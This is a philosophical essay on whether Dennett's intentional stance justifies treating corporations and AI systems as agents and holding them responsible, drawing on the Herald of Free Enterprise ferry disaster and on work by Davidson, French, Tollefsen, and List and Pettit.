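# The intentional stance as a ground for treating corporations and AI systems as agents

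## The question and the basic concepts

The intentional stance, named by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Other philosophers have since applied it well beyond human beings. Several argue that corporations are agents distinct from the people who work in them, because nobody can make good sense of what corporations do without attributing beliefs and goals to them. Some now say the same about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who treat a company as an agent often blame it too, but philosophers disagree about whether successfully predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as an agent is any reason to hold it responsible.

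Philip Pettit, a philosopher who works on group agency, brought a shipping disaster into this debate, and it has stayed there. On the evening of 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes. The assistant bosun, whose job it was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the number of dead at 193. (The official report of 1987 has 188, the deaths confirmed by then.)

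Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who held the formal investigation, blamed management as well as the sleeping crewman. He concluded that everyone involved in management shared responsibility for its failure, and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases. In June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter.

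The trial collapsed in October 1990. As the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) recounts, the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. English law allowed a manslaughter conviction against a company only through the guilt of some individual who embodied it, and the evidence was too weak to convict any such person. Much depended on whether the risk of sailing with open doors had been "obvious". Ships' masters who worked for the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* (1990), the judge told the court: "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them."

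The acquittals may mean that a guilty company got off, but they fit other readings too. Perhaps the managers were as much to blame as Sheen thought, and the prosecutors couldn't prove it to a criminal court. Or the trade as a whole may have been partly at fault. The Law Commission noted that none of the witnesses had seen the ship's way of working as an obvious and serious danger, which might suggest that other companies had similar habits. So the case doesn't show by itself that a company can be guilty of something beyond what its people are guilty of. It does show that judging the company's guilt depends heavily on what one means by saying that it killed those passengers.

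One might mean only that the company caused the deaths, which is the easiest claim to grant. Witnesses from other shipping lines described precautions that this company did not take, and the ship would presumably not have sailed as it did if there had been a working check on the doors. This claim does not require the company to have a mind, since a broken hinge could have caused the same deaths.

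Or one might mean that the company itself acted on its own beliefs and aims. On this reading, it believed, for example, that its ships were sailing with their doors shut, wanted to keep the Dover service running, and so sent the ship out. Sheen's sentence doesn't settle this much stronger claim, because "disease" and "infected" are metaphors. A sceptic will say that the beliefs belonged to the officers and the aims to the directors and shareholders, and that "the company" is shorthand for them. Lord Reid, a senior judge quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), held that a corporation has neither a mind nor hands and must act through living persons.

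Or one might mean that the company is to blame. Blaming something ordinarily presupposes that it is an agent, but the law can treat blame and agency separately. The Law Commission had argued that it is much easier to say that a corporation failed to meet a standard of conduct than that it had a particular state of mind, and that a court could therefore find a company grossly negligent without first looking for a guilty person within it. Someone who accepts that argument can want the ferry company convicted without taking a view on whether it believed anything.

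### Intentional agents, moral agents and legal persons

The claim about beliefs and aims needs a definition of agency that doesn't decide the matter in advance by requiring a brain or by being tailored to companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List offers one meant to cover people, animals, robots and firms. He defines an intentional agent as an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can interact with its environment on the basis of both, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

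His example is a cup of tea. He believes that there is tea in the kitchen, he wants to drink some, and he goes to the kitchen. Without the belief, he would have no reason to go to the kitchen rather than the corner shop, and without the desire, the belief wouldn't lead him to act. If he had both but couldn't act on them, he would stay where he was, still wanting tea. Philosophers call a state "intentional" when it is about something, as the belief is about the tea, so the word doesn't mean "on purpose" here.

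These conditions are easy to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature, and switches the heating to bring the two into line. He places the thermostat at the bottom of a spectrum that runs up to human beings, who have hopes, fears and much else, though some readers will think the example shows that the definition is wrong. Either way, it shows how modest his claim is when he calls a firm an agent. The definition does not require consciousness or feeling. The ferry company is a plausible candidate, since it gathered information about its ships and routes, had commercial goals, and ran its sailings in light of both. Whether it had anything that should be called a belief is a separate and contested question.

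A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also judge its own choices as right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and act on those judgments. Animals are the standard example of intentional agents that lack this capacity. A fox that takes a hen has a goal and a fair idea of where the hens are, and the farmer will protect them better by thinking about what the fox wants and knows. The farmer may fence the fox out or shoot it, but would be confused to reproach it, since there is no point in giving a fox a moral reason. Pettit calls agents with whom one can exchange moral reasons "conversable", and List adopts the word. Others can challenge what a conversable agent has done and get a justification back, or an admission that there is none.

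Being a moral agent is not enough to make someone responsible for a particular act. List adds that the agent must have had control over which option it took and the information needed to assess the choice, or reasonable access to that information. A person who was deceived through no fault of their own, or who had a seizure while driving, is still a moral agent but may not be responsible for what happened.

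List sees no reason in principle why a company could not be a moral agent. Whether it is one depends on how it is organised, and in particular on whether it has procedures for making judgments about right and wrong and acting on them. In the ferry case, the investigation found that no single individual at the company had responsibility for safety matters. If that is a mark of an organisation that could not properly judge its own conduct, then the sloppiness that makes people want to blame the company is also some evidence that it was not the kind of thing one can blame. List sees the problem and replies that if the company fell short of the conditions for responsibility, nobody should have permitted it to run a ferry service. That seems a good rule for the future, but it doesn't settle whether the company that sank the Herald can be blamed.

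Legal personhood is a separate concept. A legal person is whatever the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, and so to own property, employ people, make contracts, sue and be sued. List distinguishes this from moral personhood, and it doesn't require a mind. A shell company with no staff is as much a legal person as a railway is, while the fox, which is an agent by List's definition, is not a legal person. The ferry company was a legal person, so the prosecution could name it alongside seven human beings, but that doesn't settle whether it was an agent.

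The same goes for proposals to give the status to machines. A European Parliament report of 2017, which List quotes, recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. One commentator argued for the idea on the grounds that people could insure robots individually and hold them liable when they hurt someone or damaged property. Neither point depends on a robot having a mind or a conscience.

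### Causing harm, being to blame, being liable

"Responsible" is an even more ambiguous word than "agent". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story that Karin Boxer discusses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A ship's captain gets drunk every night of his last voyage, and the ship goes down. He always maintains that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court finds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart himself adds that the captain is morally responsible for the deaths.

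Causal responsibility for an outcome means having brought it about or helped to, so a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, as can a captain. Moral responsibility for a harm means being a proper target of blame for it. Legal liability means being subject, under the rules of some legal system, to conviction, punishment or an order to pay. Hart noticed that English tends to mark the difference between causal and moral responsibility by tense. Saying that a living man *was* responsible for the wreck means that he caused it, while saying that he *is* responsible for it blames him for it.

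Hart distinguished two more senses of responsibility, and both bear on the ferry. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position, such as a captain's duty to keep his passengers safe. Nobody at the ferry company had this kind of responsibility for safety as a whole. Capacity-responsibility is what the doctors in the story meant when they said that the captain was not insane and was responsible for his actions. Boxer describes it, roughly, as the ability to appreciate reasons, including moral ones, and to act on that appreciation. It is very close to what List means by moral agency.

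Legal liability and moral responsibility often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Under strict liability, which List mentions in connection with the food industry, owners or operators must pay for the harm their business does even if nobody can show they were at fault, so a court can make them pay without blaming them. In the Herald case, by contrast, the company's part in causing the deaths was hardly in doubt and an official inquiry had condemned it in the strongest terms, yet nobody was convicted of manslaughter. List and others call such a shortfall a responsibility gap, assuming that there was blame left over which somebody or something ought to have borne. Someone who thinks that all the blame lay with the managers, and that the court couldn't get at it, will see a gap only in the law.

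### From corporations to AI systems

Corporations became the usual comparison for AI because they were the non-human agents for which philosophers and lawyers had already developed accounts of agency, responsibility and legal status. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum noted the parallel as early as 1992, in a discussion of legal personhood for AI. Corporations and AI systems are also both distinct from any individual human and able to make high-stakes decisions, so when something goes wrong, the people involved may not seem to carry all of the blame.

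The fit is not perfect, as List acknowledges. A company is made up of people and can act only when some of them act. People typically design and operate an AI system, so they are causes of what it does but not parts of it. This could mean that the AI system is the more independent agent, and List leans that way. It could also mean that a company can draw on the consciences of its members, while an AI system would have to get a conscience from somewhere else.

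Suppose the best way to forecast what a ferry company will do is to credit it with beliefs and goals, and that the same is true of an AI system that drives a car or trades shares. Does that make either of them answerable for the harm it does, so that others may properly make demands of it and blame or punish it when it fails to meet them? On List's definitions, forecasting alone isn't enough, because the farmer forecasts the fox in the same way. Those who want to hold companies or machines to account have to find something that the fox lacks and show that a company or a machine can have it, or else argue, as the Law Commission did about negligence, that for some purposes nobody needs to look for a mind.

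## How interpretation attributes beliefs and goals

A farmer who keeps a fox out by considering what it wants and knows is using the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) developed the idea through the example of a chess-playing computer, asking how a human opponent might predict its next move.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An opponent who has a copy of the program can follow its instructions to work out what the computer will play. Dennett calls this the design stance. Someone taking this stance assumes that a thing has a certain design and that each part will do its job, without considering what the parts are made of. A typist does this when expecting the bell to ring near the margin. Such predictions hold as long as nothing breaks.

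Predicting a breakdown requires the physical stance, which means working from a thing's physical condition and the laws of nature. People take this stance when they conclude that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. In principle they could also predict its chess moves this way, by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until type strikes the paper, but that would take an absurd amount of work.

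Dennett thought that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to assume that the computer would choose a good move and to look for that move. This is the intentional stance. The opponent credits the computer with information, such as where the pieces stand and perhaps that its opponent can't see four moves ahead, and with goals, such as winning pieces and giving checkmate. The opponent then predicts the most rational move given the information, the goals and the rules. The prediction will be wrong if the program has a weakness, or if the opponent isn't a good enough player to find the best move.

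The same person can take the intentional stance while playing against a computer, the design stance while rewriting its program and the physical stance while repairing the machine. In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as practical, which implied nothing about whether the computer was conscious or was a moral agent. He didn't insist that it had beliefs. Anyone who disliked the word could speak of its "information store" and make the same predictions.

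Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went much further, arguing in *True Believers* that anything whose behavior the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. Interpretivists who want to count companies or machines as agents need this stronger claim, since hardly anyone disputes that it can be convenient to talk as if a company wanted things.

### The recipe

*True Believers* describes a method for predicting what a thing will do. The interpreter first decides to treat it as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The interpreter then predicts that it will do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

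In Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and some cheese at the one on its right. It ought to believe that they are there, since both are in plain view, and it ought to want to eat and stay alive. An observer can therefore predict that it will go to the right without having studied mice in mazes.

Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe belief in all the truths that bear on the thing's interests and that its experience has made available to it. Someone sitting in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but nobody ascribes a belief about it because the ratio is of no interest. The rule yields only true beliefs, and Dennett thinks that a false belief always needs a special explanation, which refers mostly to true ones. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool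 is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett doubts that anyone could count beliefs, but if someone could, he expects that the rule would cover more than nine in ten.

An interpreter first attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the thing believes to be a means to satisfying them. Nobody could work out from silent behavior a desire as specific as a diner's for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. The diner has to say so, and Dennett suspects that having to put desires into words often makes them more precise.

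An interpreter can't really work out a thing's beliefs and goals separately. Which truths are relevant to it depends on what it wants, and what its behavior reveals about its wants depends on what it believes. A mouse that runs towards a cat may no longer want to live, or it may not have seen the cat. Dennett acknowledged this circularity and tried to constrain interpretation by appealing to the creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. These constraints suit animals, but for something that did not evolve, an interpreter has to find another reason to expect good design, such as the purpose for which people built it.

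When a prediction fails, people usually first suppose that the agent lacked some information or weighed its goals differently. They question its rationality last. One can rescue almost any ascription by inventing further odd beliefs, so the strategy could seem impossible to refute. Dennett replies in a later paper that needing such inventions shows that the interpretation has failed, as when someone insists that a woman who pulled the trigger didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates in foil, because of some fantasy, and so on.

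### Why the lectern is not an agent

Dennett applies the strategy very widely. He says it works on mammals, birds and fish, and even on clams, which won't open again until they are convinced that the danger has passed. In his example about plants, a gardener in a place with late spring storms should choose apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also cites an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking another.

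Dennett then considers the lectern he is speaking from. One could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If fitting such a description were enough to make something a believer, everything would be a believer.

His reply is that the ascription predicts nothing that anyone did not already know. Everybody expected the lectern to stay where it was, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire afterwards to fit. He could as well have said that it was afraid of stairs. With the mouse or the chess computer, by contrast, the interpreter commits to a forecast that could turn out false, and often has no other practical way of making one. In a later formulation, which List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes, Dennett counts as an intentional system anything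 that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The lectern fails on usefulness. (Critics have other cases, such as puppets, where the predictions are useful and the trouble lies elsewhere.)

The predictions don't have to be exact. Most chess positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so a player who can't predict the opponent's exact move can still rule out most of them. Nobody can predict exactly which shares a trader will buy and sell, but an observer may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today.

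The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern. Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold. But he says very little makes them beliefs about a room, because the same mechanism could be connected to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Its inner workings have to become far more complicated, and it becomes harder to think of anything else it could be controlling. At some point, he says, we call its states beliefs about heat and about that specific room. So a test that looks only at behavior still puts severe demands on what is inside, even though it doesn't specify any particular inner part.

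Usefulness is still a problematic test for belief, because it may depend on how much the predictor knows. A householder may find it helpful to think of what the thermostat wants, while an engineer who understands it completely gains nothing by doing so. The same device would then count as having beliefs for one person but not for the other.

### Real patterns

Dennett's fullest answer to this, in *Real Patterns* (1991), uses a measure that doesn't depend on who is predicting. The paper shows six frames of dots, each with ten rows of ninety. One program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with varying amounts of random error. Some frames plainly show five black bars, but another looks like pure noise because the errors have wiped out the bars.

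Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. Listing every dot as black or white always works and takes 900 bits. For a nearly clean frame, the message "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" is much shorter. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine wrong dots would add about ninety bits. If a quarter of the dots were wrong, listing them one by one would take more than 2,000 bits, but an efficient code could still send the frame in under 800. If half were wrong, no code would save anything on average. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

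People often don't need to know the exceptions. The description "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is enough for them, and someone who used it to bet on the next dot, allowing for the errors, would make money. According to Dennett, ascribing beliefs works the same way. It gives a very short description of what people do, but with some mistakes.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how much calculation the intentional stance can avoid. The game is a grid of cells that are on or off and follow a single rule. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off. Nothing is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule patiently enough can predict the whole grid without error. Some arrangements of cells crawl across the grid, others destroy them, and mathematicians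 have proved that a general-purpose computer could in principle be built from such arrangements and so could be programmed to play chess. An observer could predict White's next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out the best move in their head. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may collide with it and break it, but it takes far less calculation.

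Dennett rejects the view that beliefs attributed in this way are only a convenient fiction. He takes the philosopher Richard Rorty to hold that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders, who encourage one another in finding it. Dennett replies that astrology's followers also think they see patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, whereas bets on what people believe and want succeed all the time. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because of what passers-by come to believe when they see it.

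Dennett's own words have sometimes encouraged the suspicion that he treats beliefs as fictions. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he sketches an emerging consensus among interpretivists that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", though nobody can do without talking of them. In *Real Patterns* he prefers to compare beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't a piece of matter that can be cut out of an object, but engineers have to take it into account to build things that stay upright.

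Jerry Fodor, the first of those two critics, thought that beliefs had to be more than this. He held that they are formulas in the brain, in a "language of thought", and that talk of beliefs works, if it does, because it dimly captures those formulas. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly original. He made a second set of frames by scattering dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced positions. Then he repeatedly picked a small strip at random and made every dot in it match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, though the program never drew a bar. The order in what people think might come about in a similar way, from many small processes, none of which is a belief. This doesn't refute Fodor, and Dennett concludes only that Fodor's theory goes well beyond the evidence.

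### Davidson and the demand for language

The American philosopher Donald Davidson arrived at a similar view from the study of language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he imagined a "radical interpreter" who arrives among people whose language she does not know at all. She notices that they say "Gavagai!" when a rabbit runs by. She cannot conclude from this alone that the word has to do with rabbits, because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and she knows neither. If they took rabbits for spirits, "Gavagai!" might mean that a spirit was passing.

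Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speakers reason more or less logically and that they believe what she would believe in their position. These assumptions provisionally fix their beliefs, so she can work out what their words mean. She may later attribute mistakes to them where she has reason to, for instance when she knows that someone couldn't see the rabbit clearly.

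Davidson held that the principle of charity is required for interpretation because someone must be largely rational to have thoughts at all. If an interpreter can't find enough consistency in what someone does, then on his view there are no thoughts to interpret. As Avramides (2025) puts it in *Charity Goes Deep*, charity is not optional. Dennett's method also begins by assuming rationality, so he and Davidson agree up to this point.

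They disagree about which creatures have beliefs. Davidson argued that a creature without language has none. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), which criticizes his argument, identifies its two premises as that a believer must have the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires interpreting what others say. The premises rest on the idea that a belief can be false, so a believer must grasp the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. According to Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated*, Davidson thought that one can have this concept of objective truth only in communication with another speaker.

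Davidson tests his view on a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and stands on its hind legs, scratching at the oak. Malcolm takes the dog to believe that the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks exactly which belief that would be. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does shows whether it thinks of the tree as an oak, as an old tree, or as a tree at all.

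By Davidson's test, the mouse, the clam, the chess computer, the farmer's fox and even a newborn baby have no beliefs. Some readers take him to have meant something milder, that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. The critic of his two premises finds his defence of both too compressed to convince, and it does seem odd that a baby should have to grasp what a belief is before it can have one. Davidson is more convincing when he argues that, without language, there is often no saying exactly what a creature believes. Dennett makes a similar point about the desire for a particular omelette. By Davidson's standard, a company has a better claim to beliefs than a fox, since it signs contracts and answers letters. But someone would still have to show that the company itself does the interpreting, and not just its staff.

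### Being an agent, or showing signs of it

Dennett holds that being a believer consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, and that having a particular belief consists in having it in the best, most predictive interpretation. On this constitutive reading of interpretivism, to be an agent is to be successfully interpretable as one. List expects many people to find this too strong, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He proposes an evidential reading instead, on which explaining a system well by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it is one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise.

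He compares it to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but isn't what makes him able to. Similarly, the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that there is gravity.

The evidential and constitutive readings usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ when the signs of belief are misleading. On the evidential reading, successful prediction is only a sign of belief, so there could be a system that we predict very well by crediting it with beliefs but that has none, and an investigator who opened it up might discover this. On the constitutive reading, being predictable in this way is what having beliefs consists in, so the investigator couldn't make that discovery without finding that the predictions would fail in other circumstances.

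List's reading is closer to common sense, but he must then explain what good interpretability is evidence of. A driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, which we can check by putting the holder in a car. On his account, good interpretability is evidence of the representational and motivational states in his definition of an intentional agent. This is close to functionalism, the view that beliefs and goals are internal states defined by their causal roles. It also means that researchers can look for these states, as some now do inside AI systems. Dennett could reply that anything that passes his test in enough varied situations will have such states anyway, as the improved thermostat did. The practical difference between the two views may then be small for complicated systems, but it is larger for systems we know only from a few kinds of behavior.

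### Whose interpretation counts

Anyone who takes the constitutive reading has to say whose interpretation makes something an agent. Interpretivists appeal to an idealised interpreter, who has all the evidence about how the thing behaves and would behave, and who applies the method without mistakes. They don't rely on actual interpreters, because a castaway whom nobody ever observes still has beliefs, and misreading someone's beliefs doesn't take them away. To say that the castaway believes there is water inland is to say that an idealised interpreter would ascribe that belief, whether or not one ever exists.

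In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it, which makes this sound like a matter of opinion. In *True Believers* he admits that he invited this reading and tries to discourage it. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed if they took it is objective. Similarly, nobody has to use a chart of the Maine coast, but whether it would keep a sailor off the rocks doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

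*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post written with AI safety in mind, recommends that people stop discussing whether AI systems will be agents and instead debate how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent given the information available to us. That may be good advice for engineers, but the second question is as much about us as about the system, because our information can change while the system stays the same.

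An idealised interpreter could also be too clever. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians might be such good physicists that they could predict human beings particle by particle. They would have no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. Would we then have no beliefs, from their point of view?

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. They might still not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Or suppose a Martian and a human compete to predict what will follow a telephone call. A woman answers and says that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine.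 The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every detail of the drive, and can't understand how the human did it. Dennett adds that a Martian who enters a contest already treats its opponent as having beliefs, and can hardly avoid treating itself that way.

This seems to me a fair answer to the Martians, but it doesn't make everything about belief independent of the interpreter.

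Davidson and Dennett both accept that two interpretations of the same person may fit all the evidence equally well. Davidson thought this harmless, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the interpretations can also make different predictions. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella. Both have predicted her behavior well over the years, with some errors, but Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown was right that time, but Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

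Idealising the interpreter would not remove this problem, since two ideal interpreters could disagree in the same way. The problem hardly matters for most predictions, but it matters a good deal when someone needs to know whether an agent had one particular belief. The court faced such a case when it asked whether the danger of sailing with open doors had been obvious to the people who ran the ferry.

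## Treating a corporation as an agent

The judge in the ferry trial looked for the guilty belief in the people who ran the company, as English law required. Philosophers who count corporations as agents look instead at how the company itself reaches decisions and how well an outsider can predict what it will do. The American philosopher Peter French gave the best-known early version of this idea in 1979. Over the next three decades, Austen Clark, Deborah Tollefsen, and then List and Pettit each gave it a somewhat different basis.

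### French and Clark

French pointed out that a corporation has what he called an internal decision structure. One part is a chart of positions, which settles who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's and not just an individual's. In his example, the executives of an oil company vote to join a cartel of uranium producers. If the right people vote in the right way, and the choice fits the company's policy, their vote is also the company's decision to join.

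French then borrowed an idea from Davidson. One event can fit several descriptions, and whoever does it intentionally under one of them is its agent under all of them. A man who flips a switch to light a room may unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because it was the same event as flipping the switch. French argued that a company's decision structure lets us describe the vote as something the company did for a reason. One executive may have voted for the cartel to please a colleague, and another to protect a bonus, but the company's reason is the one in its policy. The structure also separates the company's acts from its employees' own acts. A clerk's theft from the till, for example, is not the company's act because it does not carry out company policy.

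But rules can easily create new descriptions. The rules of chess make pushing a piece of wood count as giving check, though the wood is not trying to win. A sceptic can accept that a show of hands counts as a corporate decision and still deny that anything other than the people voting is deciding.

Clark's 1994 paper relied less on company rules and more on explanation. People often successfully explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires. Clark argued that such explanations also succeed for corporations, so anyone who takes them literally for people must justify not taking them literally for companies. The argument made Dennett's test applicable to corporations, since the intentional stance is supposed to yield successful explanations.

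### Predicting Ford and the Navy

Tollefsen (2002) argued in *Organizations as true believers* that if being a believer means being interpretable from the intentional stance, then some organisations are believers, because outsiders regularly interpret them successfully.

One of her examples is the Ford Motor Company. Petrol prices have gone up, and someone wants to predict what Ford will do. The predictor treats Ford as a rational agent and first asks what it ought to believe. As a car maker, Ford ought to believe that petrol prices have risen and that people are less likely to buy large vehicles when petrol is expensive. The predictor then asks what Ford ought to want, which is to make a profit and, in particular, to avoid losing money on its large vehicles. An agent with those beliefs and desires would try to make large vehicles easier to sell, so the predictor expects discounts.

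To predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles when petrol prices rise, one has to know that Ford sells such vehicles, that it is in business to make money, and that it is run well enough for bad news to reach whoever sets prices. One doesn't need to know who that is or how many people have to approve a change. The head of sales may privately expect petrol to be cheap again in a month, and the finance director may care only about retiring on time. The forecast is rough, as forecasts of chess moves are. It doesn't give the size of the discount, and Ford might build fewer large vehicles instead, but it rules out many outcomes, such as a sudden price rise on the biggest models.

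Tollefsen's Navy example, which Clark's paper inspired, explains an action after it has happened. During a blockade, a navy sometimes fires on other ships. The interpreter reads the published rules of engagement, which Tollefsen says embody the Navy's rational point of view, and finds that under certain conditions the Navy will fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. The interpreter treats the Navy as rational, takes its aims from the blockade and the rules, and works out what it ought to believe about an approaching boat from what its lookouts and radar can detect. If all that points to an attack, the gunfire makes sense. The interpreter doesn't have to ask whether the gunner had scruples, or whether the admiral thought the blockade a mistake, unless one of them was likely to disobey.

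This may not be the intentional stance. Someone who uses a rulebook to predict when the Navy will fire is like a chess player who has a copy of the opposing program, and that player is taking the design stance. But the rules mention hostile intent, and the person predicting still has to judge how the Navy will see a particular boat, which the rules don't specify. The Ford case is clearer because no rulebook orders the discount.

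In the same year, Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, urged social scientists to accept explanations that attribute beliefs and aims to groups themselves. She argued against dismissing talk of what groups believe as metaphor and against translating it into talk about individuals. Tollefsen (2015), in *Groups as Agents*, developed this into a full account of group belief, intention and action, covering organisations that have structure and decision procedures and outlast their members. She also held that such groups can be morally accountable.

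According to Ritchie's review, Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* departs from the functionalism that List and Pettit and many other writers on group agency adopt. Tollefsen objects that people successfully ascribe beliefs to one another without knowing anything about inner causal roles, and that functionalism would exclude many groups. She holds that interpreting a group extends the ordinary practice of interpreting a person and follows the same rules. Her argument depends on interpretivism, which, as Ritchie notes, the book openly assumes rather than defends. Ritchie also thinks an interpretivist should appeal to an idealised interpreter, whereas Tollefsen seems to have ordinary, fallible ones in mind.

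### Three standards of rationality

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) begins with a robot that scans a table for cylinders and sets upright any that have fallen over. The robot registers how things are, has a state that works as a goal, and acts on both, so it meets the three conditions for agency that List was still using ten years later. List and Pettit then ask how well something has to do these things to count as an agent. Interpreters need an answer because they must assume rationality to predict anything. List and Pettit distinguish attitude-to-fact, attitude-to-action and attitude-to-attitude standards.

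Attitude-to-fact standards concern whether beliefs match the world. The robot fails if it registers a standing cylinder as fallen. Ford meets these standards if its beliefs about the market follow the evidence, which requires people to collect sales figures and a way to get those figures to its planners. A company that still budgeted for cheap petrol a year after the price had doubled would fail, even if every driver on its staff had noticed the increase.

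Attitude-to-action standards require an agent to do what its beliefs and goals call for. Suppose Ford concludes that its large vehicles won't sell at the present price, resolves to cut the price, and never tells the dealers. Its beliefs may be true and its aim sensible, but they have no effect on what it does. The ferry company did badly by these standards if it wanted its ships to sail with their doors shut, because the ship left without anyone making sure that they were.

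Attitude-to-attitude standards concern how well an agent's beliefs and goals fit together. One department at Ford might order steel for a record year of large vehicles while another closes the plant that makes them. Even if each department had good evidence and acted efficiently on its own plan, the company would be incoherent. Companies are prone to this in a way that robots are not, partly because a committee that decides connected questions by majority vote can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each member's views are consistent.

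Tollefsen can say that an interpretation of Ford succeeds. With these standards, List and Pettit can also say which features of Ford make it succeed, and so which failures would stop Ford from being an agent. The standards don't require perfection, since that would disqualify people too.

In *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2016) argues that List and Pettit's account of group agents describes a machine. We judge a mechanical device chiefly by whether it works efficiently, but an organisation's way of turning its members' views into decisions has to suit the kind of organisation it is. A court that must choose between voting on the verdict and voting on the grounds for it needs a reason for its choice, and it can have one only if it already has some conception of itself as a court. So the procedure cannot be what creates the agent, and she denies that the simple robot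 List and Pettit use as an example is an agent in the full sense. One could reply that the founders may choose the first procedure, as an engineer chooses the robot's program, and that the organisation can revise it later. Her point counts more against calling a company a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to weigh reasons, than against the modest claim that a company has beliefs and goals.

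### From indispensable to real

List later condensed the case for group agents into a short argument. Its first premise is that nobody can make sense of what certain organized collectives do without ascribing agency to them. Its second is that if a thing's behavior cannot be explained without ascribing some property to it, we are provisionally justified in assuming that it really has that property. It follows that we are provisionally justified in assuming that those collectives really are agents.

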